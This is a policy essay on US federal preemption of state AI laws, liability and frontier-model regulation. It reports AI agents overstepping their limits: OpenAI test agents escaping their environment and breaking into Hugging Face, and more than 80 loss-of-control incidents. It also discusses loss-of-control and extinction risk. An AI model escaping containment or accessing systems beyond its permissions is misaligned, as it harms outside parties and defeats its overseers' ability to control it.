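In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. Its text, quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal laws, laws that removed obstacles to AI, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Unlike the learning period in Thierer's April comments, the moratorium placed no limit on new federal rules.

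Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and added exceptions, including one for child safety. Thierer welcomed the compromise on 30 June, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, she wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy in place before Congress blocked the states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

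In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose the ban. The result was clear, but opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed.

Republican leaders tried again in November, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) replied that Congress could not settle the division of power over AI "in a single stroke". The attempt soon stalled. Reason (2025) reported that the House majority leader no longer thought the defence bill was the best place for preemption, and that a separate bill seemed unlikely to get the 60 Senate votes it would need.

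On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing several federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order also tied some federal funds, including broadband money, to those laws, and instructed two White House advisers to draft a national standard for Congress, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The broadband condition closely resembles what Chilson and Smith had recommended in March, but that doesn't prove they inspired it.

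An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted that the president could achieve by order what Congress had refused to enact. Court challenges to state laws may also fail. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. These obstacles help explain why supporters of preemption kept returning to Congress. In January 2026 a coalition asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting framework (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

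Some of the resistance came from Utah, the Abundance Institute's home state. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* reported that one legislator called the order federal overreach. In February 2026, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), the White House opposed a Utah Republican's bill on AI transparency and child safety, calling it "unfixable". Congress still had no national framework in August, when Knapp's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) called for one.

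### Old and new claims compared

| Claim in the earlier work | Position on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People may launch new services without prior approval | Thierer defends a "try-first" policy, and Chilson and Smith want a "permissionless" federal regime | Carried over |
| Existing law can deal with harms afterward | Thierer would let states apply their general laws to harmful uses | Carried over |
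| Ratings can replace many consumer protection rules | Neither the proposals by Thierer nor the Koopman–Chilson op-ed relies on ratings | Dropped |
| States should overrule captured cities but leave them health and safety rules | Koopman and Chilson want Congress to overrule states because AI is interstate commerce | Changed, with a new reason and no stated safety exception |
| Places compete for innovators by offering friendlier rules | A single national standard would help America compete with China | Changed, from competition among states to competition among countries |

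It's easy to see why ratings disappeared. When an employer uses software to screen job applicants, the employer is the customer. Applicants can't choose the software and probably never learn how others fared with it.

### Should states compete over AI?

In his 2018 testimony, Koopman expected states to compete for innovators. Federal preemption would prevent much of that competition. A state that wanted stricter AI rules could not try them, so its neighbours could not learn from the results.

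Thierer answers that this kind of experiment fails when one large state effectively decides for everybody. When he testified, almost 50 AI bills were pending in California and more than 130 in New York. Moving to Texas doesn't help a company that still wants Californian customers. According to StateScoop, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who often writes with Thierer, told the same subcommittee that developers who train a model to satisfy one state will impose that state's requirements on the whole country. In that case, a state with lighter rules gains little, because its residents get the same restricted model.

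This reply works well for rules about how companies train models. Chicago's rules on Airbnb affected homes in Chicago, while a California rule on training could change a product that people use in Ohio. The reply works less well for rules about how a local employer or landlord uses AI, since a company can often follow those in one state without changing its product elsewhere. The moratorium covered both kinds of rules. Thierer's later distinction between development and use therefore improves on the bill, although he would still bar states from requiring audits that might reveal discrimination by a local employer.

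In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Frazier also linked AI to the older argument about land use by comparing proposed AI audits and reporting duties to the procedures that have slowed housing construction. Each procedure may look harmless, but together they can stop people from building. His comparison is a reason to consider the combined burden of state rules, but a federal government can accumulate procedures just as easily.

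### Preemption without a federal replacement

Critics objected most strongly that the moratorium would have blocked state AI rules without setting a federal standard to replace them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that Congress usually sets such a standard when it preempts state law. The Center for American Progress, in a report on moratoriums and preemption, warned that people would lose state safeguards while the industry gained power.

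State legislators including Bahner, Elkins and Priestley answered Frazier and Thierer directly in *When it Comes to AI Policy*. They pointed to deepfakes, job losses and the exploitation of vulnerable consumers, and cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. That poll is awkward evidence for state power, since a federal agency could replace state regulation and so make preemption acceptable.

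Thierer replies that states would still have their general laws. The moratorium's text largely supports him, so it would not have left AI outside the law. But general laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, and legislators often write specific rules to fill gaps left by general ones. Hamilton, Koopman and Zaiac praised Arizona for letting cities write health and safety rules specifically for short-term rentals, even though the cities had kept their general laws against fraud and assault. By that standard, the moratorium went too far.

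Thierer's September proposal partly answers the objection because it would make federal bodies responsible for frontier safety. Whether they could replace state laws depends on the powers Congress gives them. The institute he would put in charge mainly develops voluntary standards, which don't bind companies as state laws do.

### Would Washington regulate more lightly?

Koopman's case for overruling cities assumed that special interests have less power at higher levels of government. Critics of AI preemption argue the opposite. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, argues that large AI companies would "get to tell Washington what they want" while state representatives were powerless to protect their constituents. Both arguments can be right, because a hotel association may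 have the most influence in a city, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may have the most in the capital. But Congress would probably not have rejected the moratorium so decisively if AI companies had captured it.

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the federal government was considering restrictions of its own, which would require developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as drug companies must for new medicines. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post on Chilson's newsletter, responded with the old argument that prior approval has hidden harms. American regulators, it noted, approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and it cited estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

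The administration backed away from Hassett's comments, but on 12 June it used export controls to suspend access to the AI company Anthropic's newest models for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) objected to the suspension. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they warned that such unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. Their objection is consistent with permissionless innovation and with the warning Chilson and Koopman gave a year earlier about vague powers.

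It also exposes a weakness in the case for preemption, which would remove state restrictions but let the federal government add its own. Thierer's original learning period would at least have limited new federal mandates, but it might not have stopped this order, which relied on existing federal powers.

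## Does the argument hold for advanced AI?

Chilson and Thierer's objections to new federal powers assume that the government can usually wait and deal with harm once it occurs. Waiting works only if somebody notices the harm and works out what caused it. The harm must also be limited, and money or a change of practice must be able to repair most of it. Victims or officials must be able to find whoever is responsible, and that party must be able to pay. Lawmakers must also be able to fix bad or missing rules before much more harm occurs.

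The economist Steven Shavell proposed a similar test in 1984, when he compared lawsuits with safety rules. He thought lawsuits deter harm poorly when the people who cause it can't pay for all of it or probably won't be sued. But he thought lawsuits have an advantage over rules when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, which is often true in AI.

### Hiring tools, medical advice and chatbots

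Hiring software meets most of these conditions. Rejected applicants know which employer turned them down, most employers can pay, and a court can award lost wages. But discrimination is hard to detect because it shows up only in data on many applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead, so existing law may reach the software company as well as the employer. A rule requiring records of whom the software rejects would make such cases easier to prove, much as Uber's trip records helped with complaints about long routes. The rule would apply *ex ante*, but its purpose would be to make lawsuits more effective.

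Medical advice from a chatbot is a harder case. A patient may never learn that the advice was wrong, and nobody can reverse a death. The same mistake can reach many people, although the company can correct the model for all of them at once. The company is also easy to find. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice.

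Those states did not have to wait for new AI laws. Florida, for example, sued for negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). This supports Thierer's view that general laws apply to chatbots, but it does not show that the states will win, or that a lawsuit can do much for a family that has already lost someone.

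### Harms too large or too fast

The most capable models fit the conditions much less well. A company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion wants to run a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $1 billion, a company that cared only about money would skip it, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage.

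The responsible party may also be hard to find. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, others can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall every copy.

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) criticise Thierer by name. They accept that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and they think excessive rules on nuclear power may have deprived people of cheap, clean energy. But hardly anyone believes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, it will probably have military uses of similar importance. They think people who want government to stay out usually assume, often without saying so, that AI will not become that powerful.

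That assumption has become harder to defend. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. In November, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

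The comparison with nuclear weapons does not by itself refute Thierer, because he named uranium possession as an obvious case for restriction. Winter and Bullock's argument about time is harder for him to answer. A government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so one that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Congress passed 27 laws in 2023. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

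Winter and Bullock reject the idea that AI companies should need a licence for each model. Like Thierer, they start from the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. They want the government to collect information, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire more experts, so that it can act competently if it has to. Some of this would take very little effort. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

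They go too far when they say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such preparation because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. Almost any programme could pass that test, so a government can't use it to choose which ones to fund. Their case for reporting rules does not depend on this claim.

### What Thierer concedes

Winter and Bullock say Thierer would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. But in his 2025 testimony, Thierer also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a role in overseeing frontier models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to fund that centre and expand its role, so the two sides are closer than their essay suggests.

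Thierer's general theory also allows precaution against some extreme harms. Losing control of a very capable AI system would meet two of his conditions, since it could be irreversible and catastrophic. But he also requires the harm to be highly probable and tangible. Nobody can show in advance that losing control is highly probable, and the harm may not be tangible until it happens. Read strictly, Thierer's test would not justify precaution against a 5 percent chance of human extinction, although few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. The probability needed to justify a restriction should fall as the possible harm grows, as it does in the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer recommends for other cases.

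In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, replies that this extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. This is a reasonable objection to the claim of inevitability, but the case for safety rules does not depend on that claim. Kraus (2025), who reviewed the same book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, judged its case unsettled, which is a reason both to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty and to take precautions. Winter and Bullock assume only "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years.

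### Early rules, delay and foreign rivals

Defenders of permissionless innovation also say early rules lock in mistakes, and Winter and Bullock give a good example. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, so it could update the definition quickly. But this would give officials the kind of discretion that Koopman and Chilson distrust.

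Delay can cause deaths, as Chilson's newsletter argued about heart drugs. Amodei accepts this. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so slowing it down could also increase the risk of catastrophe. These are strong arguments against a long ban or a slow approval process, but much weaker ones against a duty to report accidents, which need not delay anything.

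The last reply is that foreign rivals such as China won't wait, which is a version of Koopman's argument about innovation arbitrage. Amodei himself rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This competition is a good reason to keep rules light enough that American companies stay ahead, but it does not justify careless testing, such as letting experiments attack other businesses.

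### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. This makes the case a useful test of the claim that existing law is enough.

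In some ways this is a favourable case for the argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and has the money to pay a penalty, and the damage seems limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Officials also acted fairly quickly. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and Bonta sued within four months of the attack.

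Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total cost could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, or if it granted Bonta's request that OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The amount would depend on how a judge counts violations and profits, which may have little to do with how dangerous the tests were.

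A bigger problem is that OpenAI has much of the evidence. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed signs of the escape and realised what had happened only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with Bonta.

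If Bonta's account is right, less capable victims might never have discovered who attacked them. They also couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a safer AI company, just as a pedestrian can't choose a careful Uber driver. Prompt reporting of such incidents would help courts as well as regulators.

Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would work much like an *ex ante* rule for one company. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone). If so, that is a good argument for a law that applies to all of them.

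### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

Amodei proposed such a law two weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to VandeHei and Allen, he also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases.

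David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. Koopman made the same argument about Virginia's licence fees for ride-sharing companies.

An established company's support for a rule is a bad sign when the rule mainly raises its rivals' costs and does little for the public. The minimum fare proposed for ride-sharing in Washington, D.C. is a clear example, since a higher fare makes nobody safer. But companies can also profit from useful rules. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. The bootleggers' support did not prove the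 Baptists wrong. A better test of a rule is who would bear its cost, whether it would reduce a real danger, and whether people with nothing to gain also want it.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict Anthropic too, though it might also protect the company's lead if every competitor had to wait. Anthropic has already postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Sacks has a stronger case on the plan's audits and resident evaluators, which could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Congress could exempt small developers, but DeepSeek's success shows that a small training budget can still produce a strong model.

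Some people who want regulation also distrust Amodei's role in it. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself when Anthropic is winning the race. Noah (2026) wants rules in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* but would not leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Koopman's criticism of licensing boards applies here, because AI companies that choose and pay the evaluators may gain the kind of influence that dentists had over North Carolina's dental board.

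Sacks prefers product liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he told the labs to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". His concern about private agreements between competitors is reasonable. But product liability mainly covers harm from products that a company has put on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. From 9 December 2026 the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so injured people won't need to prove negligence, but it also has reporting rules for the most powerful models.

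*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared companies' voluntary safety policies and found large gaps. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the companies' plans for preventing a loss of control mostly described unfinished research.

### The case for resilience

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position. They expect even a very capable AI system to change society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. They urge governments to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm.

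The argument probably holds for hiring tools and medical software, which can do little until employers and hospitals adopt them. But Hugging Face did not have to adopt anything for OpenAI's agents to attack it. Slow institutions do not protect against that kind of harm, and they may make the response worse.

Resilience would still make it safer to allow new technology by default, because more kinds of harm would be reversible. A hospital that keeps offline backups can restore its records after a cyberattack, even if the attack came from a foreign model or one that anybody can download, which American rules might not cover.

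Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to defend itself against AI companies' unsafe experiments. A government could charge the companies for some of this protection. Many defences would also take years to build, and none could reverse human extinction.
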